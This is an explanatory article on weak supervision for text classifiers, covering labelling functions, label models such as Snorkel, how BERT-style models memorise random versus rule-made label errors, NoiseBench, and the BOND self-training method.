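# How language models overfit noisy weak labels, and how self-training and confidence reweighting try to prevent it

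## Weak labels, pseudo-labels and how errors are learned

Weak supervision trains a machine learning model on weak labels, which come from cheap but fallible sources such as keyword rules, databases or other models. Researchers use it mostly for classification, which assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as positive or negative for a film review. A clean label is one that a person has checked and that later steps treat as correct.

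Most of this work uses a pretrained language model, a neural network such as BERT or RoBERTa that has already learned much about language from large amounts of unlabelled text. To turn it into a classifier, engineers add a small output layer that scores each class, then train the network further on labelled examples, which is called fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on weak labels often gives a classifier more accurate than the labels themselves, because the network learns what the correctly labelled examples have in common. If training continues, accuracy on clean test data tends to fall as the network fits the wrong labels too. This later phase is called memorisation, and most methods in this field try to delay it or work around it.

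### How rules become labels

*Fine-Tuning Pre-trained Language Model with Weak Supervision* (Yu, Zuo and colleagues, 2020) gives, as an example of a cheap source of labels, a rule that marks any review containing "terrible" as negative. The rule is sensible, but it is easy to find reviews it mislabels. For example, it marks "Friends told me this film was terrible. I loved every minute" as negative.

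A rule like this is a labelling function, a small program that takes an example and either returns a class or abstains by returning nothing. *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation* (Lam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same illustration, with a function that returns positive for "excellent", negative for "terrible", and abstains when neither word appears. Coverage is the share of examples that at least one function labels.

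Real rule sets leave some examples unlabeled and mislabel many others. *Denoising Multi-Source Weak Supervision for Neural Text Classification* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2020) used eight sources to label Yelp reviews. Each source covered between 6.8% and 22.2% of the reviews. Together they covered 82.8%, and 71.5% of the resulting labels were correct. Reviews go unlabeled because people write rules around common words, while many reviews contain only rarer ones.

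Labeling functions also contradict each other, and the simplest remedy is a majority vote. This gives the wrong label to one of the Yelp reviews, which says that the reviewer's husband was "pleased" with the restaurant and the staff were "friendly", but that they only made "an awful dining experience somewhat tolerable". Two functions labeled the review positive and one labeled it negative, so the majority label was positive, although the review is plainly negative. Ren and colleagues trained a network to weight the functions by reliability. It gave the two positive functions 0.1074 each and the "awful" function 0.2482, slightly more than the other two combined, which changed the label to negative.

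That network uses the text of the review as well as the votes. *Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016) introduced an earlier approach of the same name that needs only the votes. Each function *i* has a probability β*ᵢ* of voting and a probability α*ᵢ* of being right when it votes. In the basic version, the functions make their errors independently once the true class is fixed. The method looks for the values of α and β that make the observed votes most probable, summing over the possible true classes of each example because the true class is unknown.

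The accuracy of labeling functions can be estimated without any correct answers, using how often the functions agree. Suppose three functions vote on every review, with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, and the two classes are equally common. Two functions agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the first and second agree 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time. The first and third agree 66% of the time, and the second and third 62%. Only two sets of accuracies fit those three rates, the true ones and 10%, 20% and 30%. The assumption that the functions do better than chance rules out the second set.

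Once each function's accuracy α is known, its vote multiplies the odds of the class it chooses by α/(1 − α). If a function with 90% accuracy votes negative and two with 70% accuracy vote positive, the odds are 9 to about 5.4 in favour of negative, or roughly a 62% chance that the review is negative. A majority vote would label it positive. The 62% is also used in training as a probabilistic label, so the classifier minimises its average loss over the two possible labels, weighted 62 to 38.

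Ratner, Bach and colleagues (2017) built this into *Snorkel*, a working system with three stages. Users write labelling functions, a label model combines the functions' votes into probabilistic labels, and an end model, usually a neural network, trains on those labels. Weighting the functions improved the end model's performance by 5.81% over an unweighted combination.

The end model is used because it can label examples that the rules don't cover. One task was to find sentences in medical papers that link a chemical to a disease it causes. All 33 labeling functions abstained on "Myasthenia gravis presenting as weakness after magnesium administration", but the trained network correctly identified the link.

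The label model's independence assumption is an obvious weak point. Ratner and colleagues give an extreme case with ten functions. Five always vote identically and are right half the time, while the other five are independent and right 99% of the time. A label model that assumes independence estimates the accuracy of the first five at 100% and of the other five at 50%, because it treats constant agreement as evidence of accuracy. Five variations on the "terrible" rule would cause similar trouble. Snorkel tries to detect and allow for such correlations, but in 2021 Zhang, Yu and colleagues still noted in *WRENCH*, a benchmark of 22 datasets, that users can hardly write perfectly independent functions.

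The extra modelling does not always help. When few examples have more than one vote, the weights can change little, and when every example has a great many votes, the majority is usually right anyway. The gain comes between these two extremes. *Stronger Than You Think* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses plain majority vote by default because earlier benchmarking had found it among the most consistent choices.

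The pipeline is still in use, and language models now write some of the rules. The system from Lam and colleagues prompts a language model to write keyword functions and adds functions of other types. It reached an average coverage of 98.9% on eleven text datasets. *SALUS* (2026) combines labelling functions with a label model to look for wrong answers in benchmarks for translating plain-language questions into database queries.

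### Random errors and errors with a cause

The harm a wrong label does depends on where it came from. Researchers often create noise by randomly changing some clean labels. *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?* (Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues, 2022) describes two standard ways to do this, both with a noise level ε, the chance that a label is wrong. Under uniform noise, the errors spread evenly over the other classes, so with four news topics and ε = 30%, each wrong topic receives 10% of a class's labels. Under single-flip noise, all the errors from a class go to one other class. Both kinds of noise are called feature-independent because the chance of an error depends only on the true class, not on the text.

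The "terrible" rule produces feature-dependent noise because its mistakes depend on a word in the review. If it is the only rule, every review containing "terrible" is labeled negative, including the positive ones, so the training data has no exceptions from which a network could learn that the rule is unreliable. A randomly flipped label, by contrast, conflicts with the labels of similar reviews.

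In related work on images, *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) compared real human labelling errors with synthetic ones at the same noise level and found that networks memorised the human errors more easily. Its proposed explanation is that people tend to mislabel pictures that are misleading.

### Why training fits the wrong labels

The usual training loss for a classifier is cross-entropy. The network turns its class scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the loss on an example is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gives to the labelled class. Training adjusts the network against the gradient, the direction in which the loss increases fastest. The gradient for each class score is the predicted probability minus the label, where the label is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others.

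Suppose the model gives the true class of a review a probability of 0.9. If the label is correct, the loss is 0.11 and the gradient on that class's score is 0.9 − 1, so its size is 0.1. If the label is wrong, the loss is 2.30 and the gradient is 0.9 − 0, which is nine times as large. The table shows 100 reviews, 80 with correct labels and 20 with wrong ones, as the model gives the true classes higher probabilities.

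| Probability of true class | Loss, correct label | Gradient size, correct label | Loss, wrong label | Gradient size, wrong label | Total pull, 80 correct against 20 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 40 against 10 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.90 | 8 against 18 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.99 | 0.8 against 19.8 |

At the start of training, all examples produce gradients of about the same size. The correctly labeled examples dominate the update because there are more of them and their gradients point in a common direction. Once the model has fitted them, their gradients shrink to almost nothing, and the wrongly labeled examples supply most of the update.

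To memorise a wrong label, the model also has to tell that review apart from similar ones, perhaps by an actor's name or an odd turn of phrase. If it had to give all 100 reviews the same probability, the correct and wrong labels would balance at 0.8 and its predicted class would still be right every time. A model with over a hundred million parameters has plenty of capacity to pick out individual reviews.

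Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, proved that the same two phases occur even in a linear classifier, so they are not specific to deep networks. The proof requires that the two classes form tight enough clusters and that the data have nearly as many dimensions as there are examples. Gradient descent first makes the classifier better at predicting the true labels of the wrongly labelled examples. The correctly labelled examples then contribute less to the gradient, and the classifier eventually memorises every wrong label. In earlier image experiments, *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) reported that deep networks learn simple patterns shared by many examples before they memorise noise.

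The "terrible" rule doesn't fit this account well, which is a problem for anyone relying on the early phase of training. The link between "terrible" and a negative label is a simple pattern shared by many examples, so a network should learn it early, along with the rule's mistakes. Zhu and colleagues measured how differently BERT responds to random and rule-made errors, and the next section covers their results.

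The simplest defence is early stopping. The engineer sets aside some examples as a validation set, checks the model's accuracy on them at intervals, and ends training when accuracy stops rising. Ideally the validation labels are clean, but a project that relies on weak labels may not have any clean ones. Zhu and colleagues used weak or noisy labels for validation too, and found that training often stopped close enough to peak accuracy when the errors were random. Errors made by rules are more worrying, because if the "terrible" rule also labels the validation set, the model is marked correct for repeating the rule's mistakes.

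Stopping early also means the model has not finished learning from the correct labels. Yu and colleagues stop even before the validation score starts to drop, which they call "earlier stopping", and leave the rest of the learning to a second stage.

### Training on the model's own predictions

The second stage is usually some form of self-training. The engineer runs the partly trained model over the data and uses its predictions as new labels, called pseudo-labels. A hard pseudo-label names one class, while a soft one keeps a probability for each class. The model that supplies the pseudo-labels is the teacher and the model that trains on them is the student, though the student may be the same network a few hundred steps later.

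Self-training can label examples that keyword rules miss. No keyword rule is likely to match "Two hours I will never get back", but a model trained on thousands of negative reviews may well label it correctly. Self-training can also replace a wrong weak label with a better prediction, if the model has not yet memorised the error.

The teacher's mistakes become the student's training data. Suppose the teacher wrongly gives "a terribly moving film" a 0.7 probability of being negative. A hard pseudo-label rounds that up to 1, so the gradient on the negative score is 0.7 − 1 = −0.3, and the update makes the model more confident in its mistake. With the correct label, the gradient would be 0.7, which is more than twice as large and pushes the score in the opposite direction. When this happens over several rounds, it is called error propagation. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised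 Learning* (2019) uses the term "confirmation bias" for overfitting to the network's own incorrect pseudo-labels.

Soft pseudo-labels do less harm when they are wrong, because a target of 0.75 pulls the prediction much less than a target of 1. But if the label simply copies the current prediction, the difference between them is zero and the model learns nothing. Methods therefore sharpen the probabilities somewhat or take them from an older copy of the model.

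Most self-training methods also filter by confidence, meaning how concentrated the predicted probabilities are on one class. *Self-Tuning for Data-Efficient Deep Learning* (2021) describes the common version, which takes the most probable class as the pseudo-label and uses it only if its probability exceeds a high threshold. Other methods, such as COSINE from Yu and colleagues, give confident examples more weight.

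These methods assume that wrong predictions tend to have low confidence. Methods that filter the original labels make a similar assumption, that an example whose loss stays small is very probably labelled correctly. *ChronoSelect* (2025) calls this the small-loss hypothesis. Both assumptions are reasonable early in training on randomly flipped labels, when the model has learned the common pattern and the flipped labels stand out from it.

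These assumptions are much less reliable for systematic errors. Yu and colleagues concede that the assumption about low confidence "may not be true unless we prevent over-confident predictions". In the earlier example, the reviewer loved every minute of a supposedly terrible film. A model that has learned the keyword rule might call that review negative with a probability of 0.95. Its loss on the wrong label would be only 0.05, so filters on loss and confidence would both keep the example.

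## Random label flips and rule-made errors compared

BERT is robust to random label errors but much less robust to errors made by labeling rules. Most of the evidence comes from experiments published between 2021 and 2024 on BERT and close relatives, which have at most about half a billion parameters and are small by current standards. Tests from 2025 and 2026 on newer models confirm only some of these findings.

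### Three phases of fine-tuning on random errors

Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021), in *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, studied only random errors. Their main dataset was CoNLL03, a named entity recognition dataset of news sentences in which people have marked each name as a person, place, organisation or miscellaneous entity. They randomly permuted up to 50% of the training labels, fine-tuned BERT on the result and tracked its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the names a model marks that are correct) with recall (the share of the true names that it finds).

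Training went through three phases. In the first, fitting, the training and validation scores both rose quickly. In the second, settling, neither score changed much for several epochs (passes over the training data). In the third, memorisation, the training score rose again while the validation score fell. The settling phase was shorter when the labels were noisier.

During settling, BERT's accuracy on the wrongly labelled words was lower than random guessing. This is expected of a model that has learned the task, because it predicts the true class and so disagrees with nearly every wrong label. BERT learned no new training examples in the third and fourth epochs. After that, its accuracy on the wrong labels rose in steps, which suggests that it found no pattern in them and learned them one at a time through repetition.

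With 30% of the labels permuted, validation performance in the settling phase was only 0.9% lower than with clean labels. Because the plateau is long, exactly when training stops matters little. RoBERTa and a later relative, DeBERTa, went through the same phases, and RoBERTa was the most resistant of the three.

The plateau depends on pretraining. When the same network started from random weights, it performed worse overall, and its accuracy on the wrong labels rose continuously, without a plateau. But not all pretraining produces a plateau. An image classifier pretrained on a large photo collection started memorising wrong labels straight away.

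The small-loss hypothesis holds up very well for random errors, because BERT takes a long time to fit the wrong labels, so their losses stay high. Tänzer and colleagues fine-tuned BERT for four epochs, recorded the loss on each training label, split the losses into a low group and a high group, and treated the labels in the high group as errors. This detector had an F1 score of 94.0% when 10% of the labels were wrong and 97.9% when half of them were.

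The same tendency makes BERT ignore correct examples when there are too few of them. Tänzer and colleagues removed most of the sentences that contained a place name from the training data. BERT needed about 25 examples of a class before it predicted that class at all, and its performance levelled off only at around 100. On a biomedical dataset, the minimum was nearly 50. A correct label from a rare class conflicts with the common pattern much as a random error does, so a filter that drops high-loss examples could well remove the rare class along with the errors. To help BERT learn rare classes, Tänzer and colleagues added a layer that assigns each word to the class with the nearest average representation. With 15 sentences containing place names, this model beat ordinary BERT by 40 F1 points on that class.

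### Rule-made errors in Hausa and Yorùbá

Errors in weak labels are rarely random, although random errors are convenient to make, so Zhu and colleagues compared random errors with rule-made ones. They flipped labels at random in AG-News, a collection of English news articles on four topics, and in IMDB film reviews. For rule-made errors, they used news headlines in Hausa and Yorùbá, two widely spoken African languages, which earlier researchers had labelled with word lists. One rule used a list of African countries and their capitals to find headlines for the class "Africa". Measured against labels from human annotators, the rules got 33% of the Yorùbá labels and 50% of the Hausa labels wrong.

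The table gives BERT's accuracy on clean test data. Early stopping used a validation set with the same kind of errors as the training set.

| Training data | Clean labels | Noisy labels, early stopping | Noisy labels, no early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News, 40% random flips | 94.4% | 92.4% | 84.5% |
| AG-News, 70% random flips | 94.4% | 85.5% | 43.8% |
| IMDB, 40% random flips | 94.0% | 85.9% | 65.1% |
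| Yorùbá, 33% rule errors | 74.5% | 64.7% | 63.9% |
| Hausa, 50% rule errors | 83.6% | 47.0% | 47.0% |

In the second row, BERT reached 85.5% accuracy even though only 30% of its training labels were correct. The errors were spread over three wrong topics, each of which received about 23% of a class's labels, so the true topic was still the most common label for any group of similar articles. With only two classes, every error goes to the same wrong label, so fewer errors are needed to outnumber the correct labels. Flipping 40% of the IMDB labels left a correct majority of 60 to 40 and lowered BERT's accuracy by 8 points.

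Early stopping raised accuracy by 42 points on AG-News when 70% of the labels were randomly flipped, but it did not help on Hausa, where rules produced the labels. Bad timing explains little of the Hausa result, since accuracy differed by only about 1 point on Hausa and 2 on Yorùbá when Zhu and colleagues chose the stopping point with clean validation labels instead. Fine-tuning also did not improve on the rules. The Hausa rules labeled about half of the training headlines correctly, and the BERT model trained on those labels classified 47% of the test headlines correctly.

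The comparison is unfair, though, because AG-News has 108,000 training articles, against 2,045 headlines in Hausa and 1,340 in Yorùbá, and the headlines average only 10 to 13 words. The Hausa labels are also unusually bad. Most headlines labelled "Nigeria" are mislabelled, partly because the rules often put political news there. Any method that relies on most labels being right will fail on that class, whatever caused the errors. Yorùbá is a better test because its correct labels remain in the majority. BERT still lost almost 10 points there with 33% wrong labels, compared with 2 points on AG-News with 40%. Zhu and colleagues did not test random flips on the Yorùbá headlines, which would have shown how much of that loss comes from the small dataset.

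They did test four methods for handling noise:

- Label smoothing moves a little of the target probability from the labelled class to the others.
- Co-teaching trains two networks, each of which picks low-loss examples for the other.
- A noise matrix holds the chance that each true class receives each label. It converts the model's predictions into predictions of the noisy label before the loss compares them, so the model can go on predicting the true class.
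- A variant of the noise matrix learns those chances during training.

The researchers gave co-teaching the true noise level and the first noise matrix the true error rates, which a real project would lack. Even so, the best gain over plain BERT with early stopping was just under 4 points on random flips and under 1.5 points on rule-made errors. On Hausa, none of the four methods helped, and co-teaching reduced accuracy to 31.7%.

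A noise matrix is a poor fit for rule-made errors in any case, because it assumes feature-independent noise.

*Handling Realistic Label Noise in BERT Text Classification* (Agro and Aldarmaki, 2023) repeated the test on the same headlines with other methods. The best was CETA, which trains two classifiers on a shared encoder and uses only the examples on which they agree. It gained 2.3 points on Hausa and 3.4 on Yorùbá. The paper's version of co-teaching scored 48.1% on Hausa, 16 points above the earlier result for the same method and data. Small differences between methods on these datasets deserve little weight, because there are so few headlines and the results depend so much on settings.

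### What the losses reveal

Zhu and colleagues looked for an explanation in BERT's losses. They recorded its loss on every training label at early stopping and tested how well a simple threshold would separate wrong labels from right ones.

A low threshold catches most of the wrong labels but also flags many correct ones, and a high threshold does the reverse. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of wrong labels caught against the share of correct labels flagged, for every possible threshold. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong label has a higher loss than a randomly chosen correct one. An area of 100% means perfect separation, and 50% means the losses don't help identify which labels are wrong.

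If a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to the true class of every review, every wrong label has a higher loss than every correct one, and the area is 100%. A model that has learned the "terrible" rule has a very low loss on the rule's mistakes, so no threshold can flag them without also flagging many correct labels.

On AG-News with 70% random flips, the area was above 90% without any noise-handling method. On the Hausa and Yorùbá headlines it was much lower, which means BERT was fitting wrong and correct labels at similar rates. The noise-handling methods did not raise the area in either case. This helps explain why they added so little, since most of them rely on distinguishing wrong labels from correct ones.

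### Why a keyword error is a pattern

BERT can treat the same number of wrong labels differently depending on whether they come from a rule or from random flips. For example, if 1,000 reviews contain the word "terrible" and 850 are negative and 150 positive, a keyword rule that labels them all negative gets 150 wrong. Randomly flipping 15% of the true labels also produces about 150 wrong labels.

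A model could classify these reviews by checking only for the keyword and always predicting negative, or by using the whole review and always predicting the true class.

| Training labels | Labels that match the keyword prediction | Labels that match the true class |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule, 150 errors | 100% | 85% |
| Random flips, about 150 errors | 74.5% | 85% |

When labels are flipped at random, a model that uses the whole review fits the training labels better than one that uses only the keyword, so training pushes the model towards the right answer. It can fit the flipped 15% only by memorising those reviews one by one. When the rule assigns the labels, the keyword fits all of them, and a model that classified every review correctly would have a higher training loss than one that had only learned to spot "terrible". The model therefore learns the rule's mistakes from the start,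 without memorising any reviews.

A learned rule also applies to new text. If the model has learned that "terrible" means negative, it will mislabel unseen positive reviews that contain the word, and its loss on their wrong labels will be low. A common way of cleaning data therefore misses these errors. The engineer splits the training set into parts, trains on some of them and removes high-loss examples from the part left out. Agro and Aldarmaki tried this on the African headlines. The label error rate fell only from 50% to 47% in Hausa and from 33% to 31% in Yorùbá, because the procedure removed correct labels as well as wrong ones. Retraining on the cleaned data changed accuracy by 0.2 points on Hausa and lowered it by 2.6 on Yorùbá.

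Real rule sets are less extreme than this example. Several rules vote on each text and sometimes disagree, so some reviews that contain "terrible" will carry a positive label. Each exception makes the keyword a little less reliable as a predictor of the label, so a model gains more from using the rest of the review.

### NoiseBench: one set of sentences, six kinds of error

The African headlines left open whether rule-made errors do more harm or whether those datasets are simply harder. Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik (2024), in *NOISEBENCH*, avoided the problem by keeping the text fixed. They took 5,885 sentences from CoNLL03 and assembled six sets of noisy labels for them, along with one clean set:

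- the original expert labels, which contain some mistakes
- a majority vote of crowd workers
- the best label that any crowd worker gave
- matches against a knowledge base
- a majority vote of 16 weak sources, including rules, word lists and older models
- labels from GPT-3.5

Each set also has two artificial versions with a similar amount of noise. One spreads its errors uniformly over the classes. The other confuses each pair of classes as often as the original set does, but the words it mislabels are chosen at random. The table shows the F1 score on clean test data of a large multilingual RoBERTa model trained on each version. The same model scored 94.0 when trained on clean labels. The noise level is 100 minus the F1 score of the training labels themselves.

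| Source of the labels | Noise level | Real errors | Uniform errors | Errors copied by class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 5.5 | 89.8 | 93.8 | 93.7 |
| Crowd, best label | 15.3 | 86.7 | 92.8 | 88.9 |
| Crowd, majority | 36.6 | 70.5 | 88.4 | 72.4 |
| Knowledge base | 31.3 | 70.8 | 90.0 | 74.5 |
| Rules and older models | 40.4 | 65.9 | 91.7 | 63.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 45.6 | 62.6 | 89.7 | 68.6 |

Real errors did more harm than uniform ones, by 17 points on average. Dataset size cannot explain this gap, because the text was the same in both cases. When the artificial errors fell in the same classes as the real ones, the average gap shrank to 2.5 points. For the rule-made labels, the real errors did slightly less harm than the artificial ones matched to them by class.

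This complicates the keyword explanation. Much of the damage seems to come from errors concentrated in particular classes, since choosing the mislabelled words at random did not remove most of the harm, as it should have if dependence on the text were the main problem. Crowd workers, for instance, mostly failed to mark names at all, and if annotators miss the names in one class often enough, the majority label for that class becomes "not a name". The "Nigeria" class in the Hausa data had a similar problem. On AG-News, by contrast, changing 40% of each class's labels to a single wrong topic did no more harm than spreading them evenly, since 60% of the class's labels were still correct.

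However, the effect of the text is probably larger than 2.5 points. Merdjanovska and colleagues matched the artificial errors to the real ones word by word, and many names are longer than one word, so the copies had more damaged names than the originals. The copy of the knowledge-base labels had a noise level of 39.2, against 31.3 for the original.

The model also learned real errors earlier than artificial ones. Merdjanovska and colleagues extended training to 100 epochs and, after each epoch, scored the model on the training sentences against both the noisy and the clean labels. With artificial errors, even those that copied the real errors' pattern for each class, the model matched the clean labels better in the early epochs, as in the settling phase that Tänzer and colleagues described. With real errors, it matched the noisy labels better from the first measurement onwards. A smaller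 model showed the same difference.

Early stopping does little if a model starts to memorise at once. Merdjanovska and colleagues checked this by using the clean test set to pick the best epoch, which no real project could do. The score, averaged over the clean and noisy versions, rose only from 77.2 to 77.8. Training on just the sentences whose labels were all correct, which also required the clean labels to identify, raised it to 86.0. Finding the wrong labels could therefore help a lot, if it can be done without already having the clean ones.

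### The effect of pretraining

Fine-tuned models are often more accurate than the weak labels they were trained on, even though the rules behind those labels offer an easier pattern to learn. Something must keep the models from fully learning that pattern, and Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) tested in *Weaker Than You Think* whether it is knowledge from pretraining.

They fine-tuned three versions of RoBERTa on weak labels. The first was pretrained on 1 million words, the second on 10 million, and the third, the standard RoBERTa-base, on about 30 billion. (The 2023 paper gives 100 billion; the lower figure comes from the researchers who trained the first two versions.) During training, they compared each model's predictions on test data with the clean labels and with the labels the rules would give.

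The two models with little pretraining fitted the weak labels faster than the clean ones and struggled to do better than the rules at any point. RoBERTa-base also trained only on the weak labels, but it agreed more with the clean ones early in training and gradually reproduced more of the rules' mistakes later. The 1-million-word model is smaller than the others, so its result reflects both its size and its limited pretraining. The 10-million-word model is the better comparison because it has the same architecture as RoBERTa-base.

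Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues had already found a likely reason in *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020), the paper that the small models come from. They trained RoBERTa on sentences that it could classify by either a grammatical feature or a superficial cue. In one task, every positive sentence had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the", while negative sentences had neither. They then tested the model on sentences with only one of the two features to see which one it had relied on.

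Models with little pretraining could recognise the grammatical features when a task required them, but used the superficial cue when both fitted the labels equally well. Only RoBERTa-base preferred the grammar with some regularity. Models therefore learn to represent a feature early in pretraining but come to rely on it much later. A keyword such as "terrible" is a superficial cue like "the", but in weakly labelled data it fits the labels better than the alternative does. A preference from pretraining can therefore delay the model in learning the rule's mistakes, but with enough training it learns them anyway.

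More pretraining on the task's own text also helps. *Task-Adaptive Pre-Training for Boosting Learning with Noisy Labels* (Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues, 2022) continued BERT's pretraining on unlabelled text from each task before fine-tuning. Accuracy rose by 2.1 points on AG-News with 70% random flips and by 4.9 points on Yorùbá, but by only 0.9 points on Hausa.

The early lead of the clean labels in the 2023 experiment is hard to reconcile with NoiseBench, where memorisation of real errors began immediately. Differences in measurement could explain this. NoiseBench took its first measurement after a full epoch, by which time a short early phase might have ended. It also scored the model on the sentences it was trained on, where memorisation shows up first, while the 2023 experiment used test data. Zhu's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Understanding, Combating, and Leveraging Imperfect Data in Natural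 Language Processing*, which brings together several of these studies, concludes that pretrained models often fit rule-made errors faster than clean labels.

### Newer and larger models

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) fine-tuned three generative models, which write their answers as text, to judge whether Yelp reviews are positive or negative. It first flipped some of the training labels at random.

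| Model | Clean labels | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 91.3% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 75.5% |
| Qwen2 (0.5 billion) | 94.4% | 90.7% | 81.6% | 57.7% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 94.1% | 91.6% | 95.1% | 85.1% |

With 20% of the labels flipped, the losses were small, as they were for BERT. At 40%, Llama-2 lost 9 points, close to the 8 that BERT lost on IMDB, while Qwen2 fell almost to chance. Size alone does not explain the models' order, because Qwen2 is larger than GPT-2 but did worse. The scores also vary a good deal for other reasons. Llama-2 did better with 30% of the labels flipped than with none, and on a question-answering task it scored 52.2 with 30% wrong answers but 73.9 with 40%. Resistance to moderate random noise seems to extend to generative models, though less dependably than the BERT results suggest. The experiment did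 not test rule-made errors.

Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, compared random label flips with rule-made errors, though in an encoder of the same general type as BERT. Their model, with about 395 million parameters, picks one of several options for a message, such as the department that should handle a support ticket. A language model wrote all 2,818 training examples. With correct labels, the classifier was right 86.9% of the time. Replacing 10% of the labels at random had no detectable effect on accuracy, and replacing 20% lowered it by 3.4 points. Changing 20% of the labels to whichever wrong option the model already ranked highest lowered accuracy by 7.4 points.

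This result at least partly repeats the older pattern. The plausible errors depend on the correct option rather than the wording of the message, so they are closer to NoiseBench's errors copied by class than to a keyword rule. Khan and Misri ran each condition once, and their use of the test items to choose the plausible wrong options may exaggerate the difference. Such errors are common in practice, though. *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (2025) found that the mistakes of language models used as labellers reflect relationships between the classes, unlike evenly spread artificial noise.

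The closest work to a test of systematic errors in large generative models is in translation. Zhu found that fine-tuning on 32 high-quality translation pairs worked better than fine-tuning on 1,024 of medium quality. Large models were less sensitive to bad examples in languages rare in their pretraining data. These experiments show that a few flawed examples can do harm, but they only compare better data with worse data. None of the newer studies tests a large generative model with equal numbers of random and rule-made errors on the same text, as NoiseBench did for RoBERTa, so it is still unclear whether greater size and more pretraining protect a model from a misleading rule.

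## BOND: a student trained on its teacher's confident labels

A model can soon start to copy the errors in its weak labels, so one response is to stop using the labels early. *BOND* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2020) does this for named entity recognition. It fine-tunes RoBERTa briefly on labels from a database, discards the labels, and then trains the model on its own confident predictions.

### Labels from a database

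The labels came from distant supervision, a kind of weak supervision that matches text against a knowledge base (a structured collection of facts such as Wikidata). Liang and colleagues first used a grammatical tagger to find words that might be names. They looked these up in Wikidata and followed each one's parent categories up to one that corresponded to an entity type. Then they matched the text against lists of names, such as surnames and football clubs, and applied hand-written rules, including one that treats a phrase containing "Inc." as an organisation.

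This procedure gives some names the wrong type. "Liverpool" could be the city or the football club, and a lookup that always picks the more common meaning will mislabel the name in many sports reports. To avoid this, BOND discards Wikidata matches that point to more than one type.

Discarding a match can also create a wrong label. In named entity recognition every word needs a label, and a word with no match gets "O", which means that it lies outside any name. Names missing from the database also get "O", so the model is trained to miss them.

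On the CoNLL03 test sentences, 81% of the names the matching marked were correct, but it found only 64% of the true names. On Wikigold, a set of Wikipedia articles, both figures were about 48%.

### The two stages

In stage one, RoBERTa learns to classify each token (a word or part of a word) from the database labels, with the usual cross-entropy loss. On CoNLL03, Liang and colleagues stopped training after 900 steps, about one pass through the data. The model's F1 score was then 75.6, compared with 71.4 for the database labels themselves. When they trained for 20 times as long, the score fell to 72.1, and precision and recall both ended within a point of those of the database labels, apparently because the model had learned to do little more than reproduce them.

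Stage two starts with two copies of the early-stopped model, a teacher and a student, and repeats these steps:

1. The teacher predicts a probability for each class, for every token in the training text.
2. A formula turns these probabilities into sharper soft labels.
3. Tokens whose highest soft label is 0.9 or less drop out of this round.
4. The student trains on the remaining tokens, for about two epochs on CoNLL03.
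5. The student's parameters replace the teacher's, and the new teacher relabels everything.

On CoNLL03 this goes on for roughly 25 rounds. If the teacher gives class *j* a probability *f*ⱼ, the soft label for that class is

*s*ⱼ = (*f*ⱼ² / *p*ⱼ) ÷ Σₖ (*f*ₖ² / *p*ₖ)

where *p*ⱼ is the sum of the teacher's probabilities for class *j* over all tokens. The student minimises −Σⱼ *s*ⱼ log *g*ⱼ, averaged over the selected tokens, where *g*ⱼ is its own probability for class *j*.

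Squaring favours the class that already leads. With two equally common classes, probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 become soft labels of 0.94 and 0.06.

Dividing by *p*ⱼ favours rare classes, which has a large effect here because most words are not part of a name. Suppose "O" has 20 times as much total probability as "organisation", and the teacher is evenly split between the two on some token. The soft label for "organisation" is then 0.95, which passes the threshold. The term "high-confidence selection" is therefore slightly misleading, since a token can pass when the teacher was undecided. Favouring names is useful when the database has missed so many of them, but it can also create false ones.

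### Results and the contribution of each part

The table gives F1 scores on the test sets of five datasets. The last column shows RoBERTa trained on clean labels.

| Dataset | Database matching | After stage one | After stage two | Clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL03 (news) | 71.4 | 75.6 | 81.5 | 90.1 |
| Twitter | 35.8 | 46.6 | 48.0 | 52.2 |
| OntoNotes (mixed text) | 59.5 | 68.1 | 68.4 | 86.2 |
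| Webpage | 52.5 | 59.1 | 65.7 | 72.4 |
| Wikigold | 47.8 | 51.6 | 60.1 | 86.4 |

BOND beat every earlier method that Liang and colleagues ran on the same labels, by 0.7 to 21.9 points. Stage one alone beat all of those methods, so much of the margin comes from RoBERTa. Self-training added 6 to 9 points on three datasets and very little on the other two.

On CoNLL03, the second stage, self-training, helped only by finding more of the names that the database had missed. Recall rose from 68.9% to 80.9%, but precision, the share of marked names that were correct, fell from 83.8% to 82.1%.

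The researchers also removed or changed parts of the method:

| Version | CoNLL03 | Wikigold |
|---|---|---|
| Stage one without pretraining | 36.7 | 18.3 |
| Stage one without early stopping | 72.1 | 49.7 |
| Stage one | 75.6 | 51.6 |
| Both stages, hard labels | 77.3 | 56.9 |
| Both stages, soft labels | 80.2 | 58.6 |
| Both stages, soft labels and selection of tokens | 81.5 | 60.1 |
| Both stages, hard labels, student restarted from RoBERTa | 78.2 | 58.6 |
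| Both stages, soft labels, student restarted from RoBERTa | 76.9 | 54.1 |

Pretraining matters far more than anything else. On CoNLL03, soft labels added about 3 points, and selecting confident labels added just over 1. Soft labels raised recall by 7 points and lowered precision by 2, as expected from dividing by class frequency.

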